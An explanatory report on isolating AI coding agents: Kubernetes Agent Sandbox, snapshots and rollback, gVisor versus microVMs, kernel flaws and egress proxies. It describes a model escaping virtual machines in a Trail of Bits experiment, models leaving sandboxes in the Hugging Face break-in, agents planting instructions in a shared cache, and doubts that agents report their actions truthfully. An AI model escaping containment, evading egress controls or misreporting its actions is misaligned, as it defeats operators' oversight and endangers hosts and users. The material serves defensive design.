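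Agent Sandbox has matured quickly since Google announced it in November 2025. SIG Apps lead Janet Kuo formally introduced the subproject on February 5, 2026 (Kuo, 2026, *Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1*). Google made the version on its managed service, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), generally available on May 20. In June, version 0.5.0rc1 moved the interface from alpha to beta and broke compatibility with earlier configurations (Kubernetes, *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!*). By November, the installation instructions referred to version 1.0.2.

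### From template to deletion

Suppose a company wants an agent to work on every failing test that its employees report. An administrator first writes a template that specifies the container image, memory and processor-time limits, and network rules. The template can include a second container with the test database, so the agent doesn't need access to Docker. But the administrator has to know beforehand that the project uses a database.

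A request then goes through these stages:

1. **Warm pool.** The administrator asks for a number of sandboxes made from the template. A controller starts them and keeps them running with nobody using them.
2. **Claim.** When a report arrives, the harness creates a claim that names the pool. The controller assigns a ready sandbox to the claim and starts a replacement.
3. **Identity.** The sandbox keeps its name even if Kubernetes replaces the pod behind it. The harness reaches it through a router, a proxy that forwards traffic to the right pod.
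4. **Suspension.** The controller ends the pod but keeps the sandbox's record and its persistent disks. Resuming starts a new pod with the same disks attached.
5. **Deletion.** The disks go with the sandbox.

Each sandbox used to get its own network Service automatically, which gave it a stable identity through a fixed hostname. In large clusters, thousands of these Services slowed networking, so Kubernetes made them optional in May 2026 (*Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.4.6!*).

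The defaults are mostly restrictive. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API* documentation, a sandbox made from a template doesn't receive the credentials that programs in a cluster normally get for controlling the cluster, and only the router may open connections to the sandbox. Google Cloud describes the network setting as "Default Deny", which could mislead an administrator, because the standard policy blocks internal addresses but lets the sandbox reach the whole public internet if the template has no network rules.

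Suspending a sandbox preserves only what is on a persistent disk, which the template has to define. A package that the agent installed elsewhere in the container is lost when the pod ends, along with every running program. An administrator can also set a time for a sandbox or a claim to expire. The default policy for both is called Retain, but its effect differs. On a sandbox, it keeps the record and its disks. On a claim, it keeps the claim but deletes the sandbox, which presumably destroys the agent's work, since Kubernetes removes a sandbox's disks when it deletes the sandbox.

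Custom settings also slow startup. Environment variables and disks have to be in place before a pod starts, so a claim that specifies its own gets a new sandbox instead of a ready one. The Kubernetes documentation describes a workaround that gives each agent a folder on one large shared disk. But Kubernetes can't limit the size of each folder, so a single agent could fill the disk and stop all the others.

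### Kata Containers and the choice of runtime

Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but leaves isolation to a runtime, the software on each machine that starts the containers. The template specifies which runtime to use. With an ordinary one, the agent runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. A newcomer who follows Kubernetes' *Secure Agent Sandbox Quickstart* without its optional steps gets this setup, because stronger isolation requires uncommenting a line in the template. On GKE, Google builds the product around gVisor, the substitute kernel.

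Kata Containers is the main alternative. When Kubernetes creates a pod, Kata starts a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and runs the pod's containers there. An agent that breaks out of its container remains inside the virtual machine. Kubernetes still treats the result as a pod, so the company can keep its container images and most of its configuration.

At the panel that Superuser covered, Kuo recommended this boundary for agents that run generated code or shell commands or use the network. Agents that only summarize text may be fine in standard containers. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA pointed out that Kata protects the machine from the agent, but that whoever runs the machine can still read the agent's data in memory. Confidential containers, which build on Kata, encrypt that memory while programs use it. A company that sends private source code to someone else's servers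 may need both protections.

The panel also discussed how far to trust an agent's own logs, and Kaiser doubted that an agent inside a sandbox would report its actions truthfully. Agent Sandbox therefore traces each sandbox's lifecycle from outside, without looking into the agent's memory.

### How many sandboxes to keep ready

SIG Apps estimates that a new pod takes about a second to start. The quickstart lists a wait of 10 to 30 seconds if the machine also has to download the image and start a virtual machine. A warm pool of idle sandboxes hides that delay from the user, but the administrator has to decide how many to pay for.

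Each request claims one sandbox from the pool, which must then be replaced. The average number of sandboxes being replaced is therefore the number of requests per second multiplied by the replacement time in seconds. With 5 requests per second and 8 seconds per replacement, about 40 sandboxes are being replaced at any moment, so the pool needs about 40.

That figure covers only the average. If requests arrive independently, the number of gaps varies around 40 with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 40), so a pool of exactly 40 would be empty about half the time. Adding two standard deviations raises the pool to 53, which would be empty about 3% of the time. Real requests cluster more than that, for example at the start of the working day, so a careful administrator would add more.

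The number of spare sandboxes needed depends as much on replacement time as on demand. If each replacement took 30 seconds, the same company would need 150 spares before adding any margin, while at 1 second it would need 5. For a busy service, the spares cost little compared with the sandboxes in use. If each session lasts ten minutes, 5 requests per second keep 3,000 sandboxes occupied, and 53 spares add less than 2%. For a small team that makes one request an hour, a single spare would sit idle nearly all the time.

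The documentation for ms-enclave, a sandbox library, gives a similar formula but multiplies by each task's running time, because its sandboxes return to the pool when the task ends. Reusing a sandbox avoids starting a new one, but whatever one task leaves behind may still be there for the next. Agent Sandbox avoids this problem because a sandbox no longer belongs to the pool once claimed.

Some agents don't need a warm pool because they can wait for a sandbox to start. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google sorts agents into three groups: coding assistants used in real time, which must start in under a second; background agents, which can wait a few seconds; and scheduled research agents, which can wait much longer if it saves money. GKE can also refill the warm pool from a reserve of suspended virtual machines, which cost a fraction as much as running machines.

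The most widely repeated performance figures for Agent Sandbox come from *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026), which reports that GKE can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds. These figures measure how fast GKE hands out sandboxes that already exist. According to Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* guide, one pool can sustain only about 70 to 85 new sandboxes per second. At 300 claims per second, a single pool of 1,000 would be empty in under five seconds. The guide recommends splitting capacity among several pools once sustained demand passes about 30 claims per second. Google doesn't give the size of the pools behind its 300-per-second figure or how long the rate lasted, so the figure is best read as a burst rate.

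A pool can also supply outdated software. When an administrator updates the template, Kubernetes by default doesn't update the sandboxes already waiting in the pool, so the next few users receive the previous version. After a security fix, the administrator should choose the setting that deletes and replaces waiting sandboxes, though it doesn't replace those already claimed.

Google expects to outgrow this design. Royal and Hockin foresee tens to hundreds of millions of mostly idle agents, and acknowledge that suspending and resuming so many is "pushing the limits of the Kubernetes control plane", the part that tracks what should run where. Their answer is Agent Substrate, a new open-source project that uses its own smaller control system to move agents on and off machines that Kubernetes has already prepared. Google's engineers therefore agree with their competitors that Kubernetes is too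 slow to make a separate decision about every short command.

### The case for renting

E2B, Daytona, Modal and Fly.io rent out sandboxes by the second or close to it, and the web hosting company Vercel has entered the market too. They all argue that an agent needs an interface designed for it, with operations such as creating a sandbox, running a command, reading a file and pausing, and that customers shouldn't have to run a cluster to get one.

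Kubernetes takes more setup than a purpose-built service such as Fly.io's. The Kubernetes quickstart has the user create a cluster, install a controller, apply a ready-made template, set up a pool, build and deploy a router, and install a Python library before the first test. The performance guide then lists 16 controller settings to adjust. On Fly.io, `sprite create` produces a Linux machine in one or two seconds. Once the Kubernetes setup is done, though, its library also creates a sandbox with one line of Python, so the two options look much the same to the programmer who writes the harness. The main difference is who has to respond when the cluster fails.

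The services are less alike than their interfaces. The commentator crystalxtang, in *Sandboxes*, describes E2B, Daytona and Modal as separate bets on how agents will work:

| Product | Designed for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Running untrusted code safely in Firecracker microVMs | Customers still manage images and networking |
| Daytona | Long sessions in a container that resembles a developer's own machine | More than a quick tool call needs |
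| Modal | General cloud computing, including graphics processors | Little control over where the work runs |
| Fly.io Sprites | Persistent virtual machines that sleep when idle | Unsuited to applications with millions of users |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Companies that want sandboxes on their own cluster | Somebody has to run the cluster |

The survey's claim that E2B is betting on agents that keep no state looks out of date, because E2B now saves a paused sandbox's memory as well as its files by default. The other hosted products were also active in the second half of 2026. Modal's CTO answered questions about a customer's sandboxes in July, Fly.io advertised Sprites in August on the home page that carries *New Feng Shui for Robots*, and Pydantic timed Daytona in September.

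A customer can outgrow a sandbox service. One AI search company told crystalxtang that it started on E2B to run untrusted code, then built its own platform when its main product needed longer sessions and persistent environments. Smaller customers can at least switch providers, because OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents both accept sandboxes from several of them. crystalxtang expects the cost of switching to approach zero. That seems right for sandboxes that last a few minutes, but a customer with hundreds of saved environments on one provider's disks would find it harder to leave.

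Renting doesn't remove the need to control who may use the sandboxes. In July 2026, according to a statement that Willison quotes from Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, a Modal customer had left an address open through which anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face used that address. Bubna said that Modal's own isolation had held. The router in Kubernetes's Agent Sandbox had a related weakness, since it forwarded some internal requests without checking who had sent them. The June release tightened the checks and added optional authentication. Both weaknesses were in access control, not isolation, so an administrator should require a login for every request that can start or control a sandbox.

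### Snapshots and duplicates

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes of its memory. If it includes memory, a paused test run can continue from the same line. If it includes only the disk, the files are still there, but the sandbox has to start up again and the programs that were running have stopped.

E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a choice between saving a paused sandbox's memory and disk, or only its disk. E2B estimates that saving memory takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte, so a sandbox with 8 gibibytes would need roughly half a minute to pause. Network connections break in either case. In Agent Sandbox, ordinary suspension keeps only the disk, although the SIG Apps blog says environments "resume exactly where they left off". Saving memory requires a separate feature that only GKE offers and that, according to Kubernetes' *Snapshots* guide, works only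 for sandboxes that use gVisor.

Restoring one part of the state without the other causes confusing errors. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast rollback for agents, criticizes the open-source agents SWE-agent and OpenHands for undoing changes with Git, which restores the project's files but not the running programs. Suppose the agent fixing the test edits the web application, starts it, and then decides to go back. Git restores the old files, but the application in memory still runs the new code, so the agent tests a version that no longer exists on disk.

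A snapshot can also start more than one sandbox. The harness could prepare the project once, with its packages installed and its database filled, and then start five copies so that five agents can try different fixes. Tensorlake, another sandbox provider, documents this use separately from suspending, which only pauses and resumes one machine. GKE can start a whole warm pool from one snapshot, which shortens the replacement time in the calculation above.

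Every copy made from a snapshot inherits any damage in the original, as with SideKernel's `save` command, and any passwords stored there. The safest time to take a shared snapshot is after installing trusted software and before an agent has read anything from outside.

### What a restore leaves undone

Restoring a snapshot reverts only what is inside the sandbox. If the agent has sent an email, pushed a commit or made a payment since the snapshot, the restored sandbox has no record of it. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring agents safely, treats its occurrence in agents as a new case.

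*Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example. An agent asks a service for a new access key, and the service creates one. The agent fails before it records the key, and the harness restores the last snapshot. The agent now has no record of its earlier request, so it asks again, and the service creates a second key. The first key still works, but nobody is tracking it.

Ordinary software has the same problem but good defenses against it. A payment service can give each request an identifier and ignore any identifier it has seen before. This works because a conventional program repeats its requests exactly after a restart. A language model writes its request again from scratch. In the *ACRFence* experiments, agents produced different calls after a restore, so the service treated the repeated request as new.

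Restoring a snapshot may also bring back an approval that someone withdrew after the snapshot was taken. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and counts rollback among the least studied parts of these systems.

*ACRFence* proposes recording every irreversible action somewhere the restore can't reach. When a restored agent makes such a request, a second model compares it with the record. If the two requests mean the same thing, the agent receives the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If they differ, the request counts as a deliberate new action. Keeping a record is sound, but the comparison depends on a model's judgment, and the model could mistake a repeat for a new action or a new action for a repeat. For payments and keys, a developer would do better to have the harness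 create a fixed identifier for each action and keep it outside the sandbox. This is another reason to follow OpenAI's advice and run the harness outside. *Safe to Resume?* found no general mechanism that ties arbitrary outside actions to an agent's snapshots, so each service needs its own arrangement.

### Throw the sandbox away or keep it

When a suspended sandbox costs little to keep and resumes with its files intact, engineers have less reason to delete it. They disagree about whether keeping sandboxes is an improvement.

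When Google launched Agent Sandbox, it took the strictest form of the disposable view, writing that each tool call needs a new isolated sandbox for security reasons. At the Superuser panel, Hema Bontha of NVIDIA described an agent's lifecycle as a "short-lived deploy-execute-kill loop" that leaves nothing in memory for the next agent to find. A malicious package then lasts only as long as the task that installed it, and an experiment that ruins the system needs no cleanup.

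One sandbox per tool call is hardly workable for a coding agent, because a package installed in one call must still be there when the agent runs the tests in the next. Google's interface supports long-lived sandboxes, and the June release changed its example tools to reuse a sandbox across several calls because this was faster. In practice, the choice is between deleting the sandbox after each task and keeping it indefinitely.

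Mackey (2026), Fly.io's chief executive, argues in *Code And Let Live* that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" and that agents should have computers, meaning machines with lasting storage that don't vanish after one job. Fly.io had sold disposable sandboxes for years, and Mackey acknowledges that the company also sells the replacement the essay introduces.

The complaint about rebuilding is the most convincing. Developers don't set up a new machine for every change they make, yet many agents reinstall a project's packages for each one, and companies spend heavily on snapshots to avoid the wait. Mackey adds that teams build outside databases and file stores only because the files an agent writes may not be kept. Time limits are another annoyance. Mackey guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes, but had one agent build a documentation site by testing its examples one at a time,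 which could take far longer. And an agent that stays with the application it built can read the logs and repair errors as users run into them.

*The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains how Fly.io made this affordable. A Sprite is a Linux virtual machine with 100 GB of storage. Fly.io's older machines could take over a minute to create, mostly because each customer supplied a different container image. All Sprites start from the same image, so any server can keep empty ones ready. The permanent copy of the disk is in object storage, a service that stores data across many machines, and the server's own drive is only a cache. A Sprite can therefore move to another server without Fly.io copying its disk. For the same reason, a checkpoint, Fly.io's name for a disk snapshot, mostly records which pieces of data belong to it.

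A Sprite pauses after about 30 seconds without activity. According to *Lifecycle and Persistence*, Fly.io first freezes the Sprite's memory and can wake it in 100 to 500 milliseconds with its programs still running. After a longer wait, Fly.io discards the memory, so only the files remain and waking takes one to two seconds. The customer pays for computing only while the Sprite is active, which removes the old financial reason for deleting it.

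Mackey's claim that agent sandboxes had no lasting storage was already too broad in January 2026, because Google had announced persistent sandboxes for Kubernetes two months earlier. Mackey also predicts that people will keep small personal applications running on the machines where agents built them, and runs one such application to manage the children's devices. Mackey says most of the Fly.io team doesn't believe this prediction. The article on the design of Sprites recommends building and testing an application on a Sprite, then moving it to Fly.io's conventional machines once it has to serve many people.

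Persistent machines can still lose data. On Fly.io's forum in early 2026, one customer reported in *Sprite got reset after error* that a Sprite had come back empty after a failure, before the customer had made any checkpoint. Fly.io suggested restoring an automatic checkpoint. In *User Error?*, another customer described reconnecting to what looked like a new machine. A few complaints from the product's first months are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they support the advice in Fly.io's *Checkpoints* guide that a checkpoint is no substitute for Git. An agent should push its commits to a server outside the sandbox, whichever kind of sandbox it uses.

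The security objection is harder to answer, because a malicious package, an altered setting or an injected note stays on a persistent machine for as long as the customer keeps the machine. Restoring a checkpoint helps only if someone notices the problem and knows which checkpoint came before it. Fly.io lets an agent create and restore checkpoints from inside its Sprite, which is convenient for unattended experiments. But the software that manages the checkpoints runs in the same virtual machine, separated from the agent by a container, so an agent that escaped the container could presumably tamper with them.

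Deleting every sandbox doesn't solve this problem if the sandboxes share anything that lasts. A shared writable cache, for example, gives a company a persistent environment even if it didn't plan one. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did.

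Whether to create a new sandbox for each task or keep one for many tasks depends mainly on whose text the agent reads. An agent that sorts bug reports from strangers should get a new sandbox for each report, made from a template or a snapshot that no agent has touched, and should have no write access to a shared cache. A developer who spends a month with an agent on one project gains more from a machine that keeps its packages and databases, and can limit the risk by rebuilding it from time to time.

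## Whether a shared kernel is strong enough, and what a separate one costs

Every sandbox needs a boundary between the agent's code and the host. Process sandboxes and containers expose the host's kernel to that code, while a virtual machine exposes only the monitor and the hypervisor, which offer far less to attack. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, concludes that agents that run generated code need something stronger than a standard container, because one kernel flaw is enough to escape it.

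The dispute over shared kernels is about how much kernel flaws matter in practice, and whether avoiding them justifies the overhead of a separate kernel. Companies that chose a shared kernel for laptops did not necessarily think it was stronger.

### gVisor, the middle course

gVisor protects the host's kernel without requiring a full virtual machine. It puts a program called the Sentry between the sandboxed code and the host. According to gVisor's security introduction, the Sentry is a new implementation of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking, written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

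Suppose the test runner starts another program and then reads a file. gVisor intercepts both system calls. The Sentry can start the program using its own records of what is running in the sandbox. To read the file, it may need data from the host. If so, it checks that the sandbox's configuration allows this and then makes a limited system call of its own. It never passes the test runner's call to the host's kernel. To escape the sandbox, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry is allowed to use.

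The Sentry runs as an ordinary process on the host, so gVisor can work on machines that don't support virtualization. But intercepting every system call takes time, and *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) calls this one of the design's most fundamental performance problems. Compatibility is another weakness. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a Linux process sandbox, warns that build tools can depend on details of Linux that a substitute kernel doesn't reproduce.

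### What the record of flaws shows

The most detailed comparison of strength is in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). They examined five agent sandboxes and counted the flaws disclosed between May 2024 and May 2026 in each one's engine, the program that does the isolating. They also checked how many of the host's more than 400 system calls each engine is allowed to make.

| Engine | Type | Disclosed flaws | Could lead to an escape | System calls allowed |
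|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Ordinary containers | 4 | 4 | No filter in the product tested |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 3 | 0 | 84 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 2 | 55 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | 1 | Filtered, number not established |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 0 | No filter |

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 disclosed flaws in the same two years. That count is the best statistical argument against sharing the kernel, but it overstates the danger because many of the flaws presumably affect hardware or features that sandboxed code can't reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered it infeasible to sort them all.

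The engines' flaw counts need careful interpretation too. Firecracker had the strictest filter, but the filter couldn't prevent the two flaws in Firecracker's own code. Neither flaw came with a demonstration of a full host takeover. libkrun's count of zero may only mean that few people have looked, since its developers document no fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs). Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their measurements into a ranking, and no engine does best on all of them.

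They also found that a strong engine helps little if the product uses an old version of it. Arrakis had kept the same version of its engine, Cloud Hypervisor, for 471 days and lacked the fixes for both of that engine's flaws. E2B's default Firecracker version for self-hosting customers was 399 days old and lacked a fix that had been available for 44 days. E2B does not publish which version its own cloud uses. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, had all the current runc fixes in its default installation.

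### Copy Fail and Januscape

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights on most versions of Linux. The flaw dated from 2017 and could also be used to escape containers, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Docker reports that most Linux distributions had no fix ready, so its engineers changed Docker Engine to protect containers on vulnerable hosts. Their first attempt broke 32-bit programs. A working exploit was circulating by May 1, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026).

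E2B says Copy Fail did not endanger its hosts because each sandbox has its own kernel. An agent could have used the flaw to take over its own guest, but would have needed a separate flaw in Firecracker to reach the host. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it agrees with the analysis by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who add that flaws of this kind mostly don't affect gVisor either.

Januscape, disclosed on July 6, was a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so even a guest with its own kernel depends on some of the host's. The flaw could let code in a guest take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* lists two conditions: the code needs administrator rights in the guest, and the host has to offer nested virtualization, the ability to run one virtual machine inside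 another. Agent sandboxes such as Docker's deliberately grant those rights, so turning off nested virtualization where nobody needs it is a sensible precaution. Ubuntu advises that the fix goes in the host's kernel, so updating the guests is not enough.

Kata Containers also had an escape flaw that July. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, locates it in the program that shares files between host and guest. File sharing is one of the connections that make a virtual machine useful to an agent.

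### When the agent looks for the flaws

Exploiting a kernel or monitor used to require rare skills, so a developer could reasonably assume that a confused coding agent didn't have them. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an experiment that weakens that assumption. A researcher at the company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, to escape from a virtual machine on the researcher's own Linux computer. The virtual machine used QEMU, a monitor that supports a wide range of hardware.

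The company counted three escapes by the model, although the first attempt crashed the host instead of taking control of it. The researcher installed newer software after each success, and the model found other ways out, eventually using flaws that nobody had reported. Against Firecracker, the model crashed the host but did not escape. The crashes relied on kernel flaws that already had fixes.

Schneier (2026) introduces the experiment in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* by saying "It won't work", which is too sweeping because Firecracker held throughout the test. The experiment also used a single computer, which initially ran an older version of Linux, and a model told to escape. It does show that the choice of monitor matters and that installing updates a few weeks late is now dangerous. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and starting each job in a fresh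 environment, which counts against keeping one machine for months.

### Failures that did not involve the kernel

Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code that its chat product, claude.ai, runs on company servers. gVisor was among the standard tools that held up in Anthropic's products, and the part that failed was a network proxy the company wrote itself. Anthropic points out that gVisor and seccomp had withstood well-resourced attackers long before coding agents existed.

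The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence about kernels. In OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models left their sandboxes through a shared service. Separate kernels would not have closed that route. Hugging Face later corrected its report to agree with the cloud company Modal that Modal's platform had held, according to Fortune (2026). That doesn't prove that Modal's isolation can withstand a determined attack, because the models didn't need to leave a customer's container to launch further attacks.

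Prasakis leaves the comparison between Seatbelt and microVMs open because the answer depends on the threat model. Either can stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, but a microVM protects better against an agent that might exploit an unknown kernel flaw. Neither stops an agent from leaking source code that it has permission to read and send. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison can't settle the question for Mac users because they ran all their tests on a Linux server.

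### Startup time

The best-known figures for microVMs come from Firecracker's specification, which sets limits of 125 milliseconds to start and 5 MB of extra memory. Amazon chose light test conditions for both. The start time runs from the request to start the guest until its first program begins, with a minimal kernel and disk and no text console. The memory limit covers only the monitor, tested with a guest that has one processor and 128 MB of memory. An essay on Docker's site cautions against applying these numbers to Docker Sandboxes, which uses a different monitor.

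More recent figures are similar. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each job its own Firecracker microVM, reports startup times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. That is comparable to the 195 milliseconds Pydantic measured for a Docker container. A Linux process sandbox starts much faster, in about 5 milliseconds according to *Sandlock*. These tests ran on different machines and stopped timing at different points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

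The effect on a developer depends on how often the harness starts a sandbox. If an agent runs 200 commands and each gets a new container, startup adds 39 seconds at Pydantic's rate, compared with one second at Sandlock's. A harness that keeps one virtual machine for the whole session has that delay only once.

This weakens Cursor's objection to startup time, though Haugland also cited memory. In April 2026, Docker agreed that general-purpose virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of resources, but said its new monitor starts fast enough that developers have no performance reason to avoid it. Like Cursor, it published no measurements. The exact startup time matters less if the user keeps the sandbox between sessions, as Docker allows, but the objection to memory use is harder to answer.

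### Memory for 20 agents

Suppose a developer runs 20 agents in parallel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded how much memory three microVM products give each guest by default. The other figures in this table are measurements and estimates by Pydantic and Cloudflare, which both sell language runtimes.

| Design | Memory for one agent | Memory for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, a language runtime | 2 MB, plus the program's data | 40 MB, plus the programs' data |
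| Process sandbox | Whatever its programs use | Whatever their programs use |
| Container | Hundreds of MB | At least 2 GB |
| E2B microVM | 0.47 GiB | 9.4 GiB |
| Microsandbox microVM | 0.50 GiB | 10.1 GiB |
| Arrakis microVM | 18.4 GiB | 367 GiB |

The microVM figures are upper limits, because a host usually supplies memory only when the guest first uses it. Twenty newly started guests would use much less. Their monitors would together add about 100 MB at Firecracker's published rate. The figures for processes and containers have no such limit, and 20 large test suites could fill a laptop's memory under any design.

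The smaller microVM defaults may also be too small for real work. A project with a compiler and a database could easily need 4 GiB per agent. The limit for 20 agents would then rise to 80 GiB, more than most laptops have. Arrakis's default would be too high even for the 64 GiB server that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested on.

The main disadvantage of a microVM is that it can hold on to memory after the tests have finished. When a test runner exits in a process sandbox, the operating system can immediately give its memory to other programs. In a microVM, the guest kernel may keep memory for files it has read because it can't detect that the host is running short.

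*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the problem of unreleased memory on the servers where the AI company DeepSeek trains agents. About 90% of its sandboxes average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so DeepSeek can put many of them on one machine. But little prompts a guest to release memory it doesn't need. Half of the microVMs last longer than 15.5 minutes, and the longest-lived 1% last more than three hours, holding memory they may no longer need. Another paper, *Tide* (2026), is about reclaiming memory that an agent's microVM needs only during some phases of its work.

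### Disk-heavy work and nested virtualization

A program that mostly calculates loses little speed in gVisor. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary memory access has no overhead once the Sentry has set it up. Programs that make many system calls slow down more. According to a 2021 post on gVisor's site, an intercepted call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a native one. At those rates, a build that made a million calls would have taken about 0.7 seconds longer. gVisor has since introduced a faster way to intercept calls.

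File access is a bigger concern. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, estimates that gVisor makes sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower and adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. According to the paper, this is acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's answer. A coding agent, however, can spend minutes running a test suite. If a test run spent 60 seconds reading files, gVisor would add 12 to 24 seconds per run at these rates. MicroVMs can also be slow to read a project folder shared through a program on the host, so it is usually better to keep packages and temporary files on the guest's own disk.

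Many companies rent virtual machines instead of physical servers. They can run a microVM inside one only if their provider offers nested virtualization, and some don't. Nested virtualization also slows programs down. gVisor can run without hardware virtualization, and its *Platform Guide* says this method often performs better inside a virtual machine. Since Januscape, administrators also have a security reason to leave nested virtualization off. Arrakis makes it available to guests by default, which gives hostile code more of the kernel to attack.

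### One developer's laptop, or a server shared by strangers

On a developer's laptop, a shared kernel normally matters only if the agent runs an attacker's code and that code contains an exploit that works on that version of the operating system. The attacker often has easier options, because the default process sandboxes let the agent read most of the disk, users approve exceptions, and the developer will eventually run what the agent wrote. A virtual machine helps with the first two mainly because it hides the rest of the disk and needs fewer exceptions, and only partly because it has its own kernel.

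For supervised work on a familiar project, a process sandbox on an up-to-date computer is a reasonable choice. It uses less memory than a microVM and can run native Mac tools. The case for a microVM becomes much stronger when an agent works unattended on text from strangers, or when the model is good at finding security flaws. Such a model could write its own exploit, so an attacker wouldn't need to supply one.

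On a server shared by strangers, an attacker can open an account, run hostile code without having to trick an agent, and keep trying. A successful escape could also expose every other customer on the machine. *Tide* assumes that agents from different customers need a stronger boundary than an ordinary container, and reports that hosted agent platforms such as E2B now prefer microVMs. MicroVMs waste memory, but a provider can treat that as a business expense and spread it over many customers.

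gVisor is a credible alternative on servers, particularly where nested virtualization isn't available. gVisor's *Production guide* recommends it for platforms with many customers, but advises against using it for every application because of the overhead. Anthropic relies on it to keep claude.ai's users apart. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks between customers from their study, so their figures can't show whether gVisor or a microVM is better for this purpose. Before choosing a provider, a customer should ask how soon it installs fixes for the host's kernel and the monitor, because neither gVisor nor a microVM protects anyone from a published flaw that the provider hasn't fixed.

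## Network access and credentials: what a sound sandbox can still lose

A separate kernel does not prevent losses through connections the sandbox permits. If most losses happen this way, the choice between a container and a virtual machine matters less than which outside addresses the sandbox may contact (egress control) and which passwords and keys it holds.

Some evidence supports this view. In the two cases that Anthropic says taught it the most about containing Claude, data left through a permitted path. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, lists egress control among its three mandatory measures but only recommends a separate kernel. It also only recommends keeping secrets away from the agent, so its ranking supports the argument about networks better than the argument about credentials.

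Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta": text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, considers a leak likely when an agent has all three, and calls egress control the most underrated safeguard. Almost any project gives a coding agent the first two, so network access is usually the easiest of the three to restrict.

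Isolation still matters, because code that escapes to the host gains the host's network connection and any keys stored there. Some other losses do not go through the network. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* was written by a member of a team that presented seven sandbox escapes from coding tools at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. The escapes came from interactions between a restricted agent and trusted software outside its sandbox, as can happen when a developer's own Git runs a hook that an agent wrote.

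### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general problem in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and keep it from passing that data to the program's owner. Even without access to the customer's other files, the program could store the data for later, send it to another program, or encode a little of it in the bill that its owner receives. It could also vary its use of the processor so that another program could read a signal in the machine's load. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel.

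Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call other programs isn't much use. Lampson therefore added a rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined.

A coding agent needs to reach its package registry and its model provider, much as Lampson's program needed to send a bill. Hostile code in its sandbox has little reason to use covert channels when it can send whole files through a permitted website. Lampson's rule about calling other programs is harder to satisfy, because nearly everything useful on an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) is a large service the developer neither controls nor confines.

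### How a filtering proxy works

A proxy is a program that forwards network traffic for other programs, and most egress control depends on one. When the agent with the failing test tries to install the missing package, the process has four steps:

1. **No direct route.** The sandbox has no outside connection except the one to the proxy.
2. **Request.** The package manager asks the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, to connect it to the registry.
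3. **Check.** The proxy looks for the registry's hostname on the allowlist.
4. **Result.** If the name is there, the proxy forwards the traffic. If not, it refuses the connection, or the harness asks the user.

The other steps achieve little if code in the sandbox can reach the network directly. A harness can use environment variables to direct programs to the proxy, but hostile code can ignore them, so OpenAI tied firewall rules to separate Windows accounts. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring system for sandboxes, published in March 2026, that gives such voluntary settings 1 point out of 4 for strength and no enforcement 0. The system also scores network limits and credentials separately from isolation, so a strong kernel boundary doesn't raise the network score of a sandbox with an open network.

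The proxy has to run outside the sandbox because an agent that could edit the allowlist could approve its own destinations. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that when a user approves a host in Claude Code, it is added to the allowlist for later commands. NVIDIA considers this inadequate and wants the user to approve every connection that breaks the normal limits. An administrator can instead have Claude Code refuse all unlisted hosts without asking.

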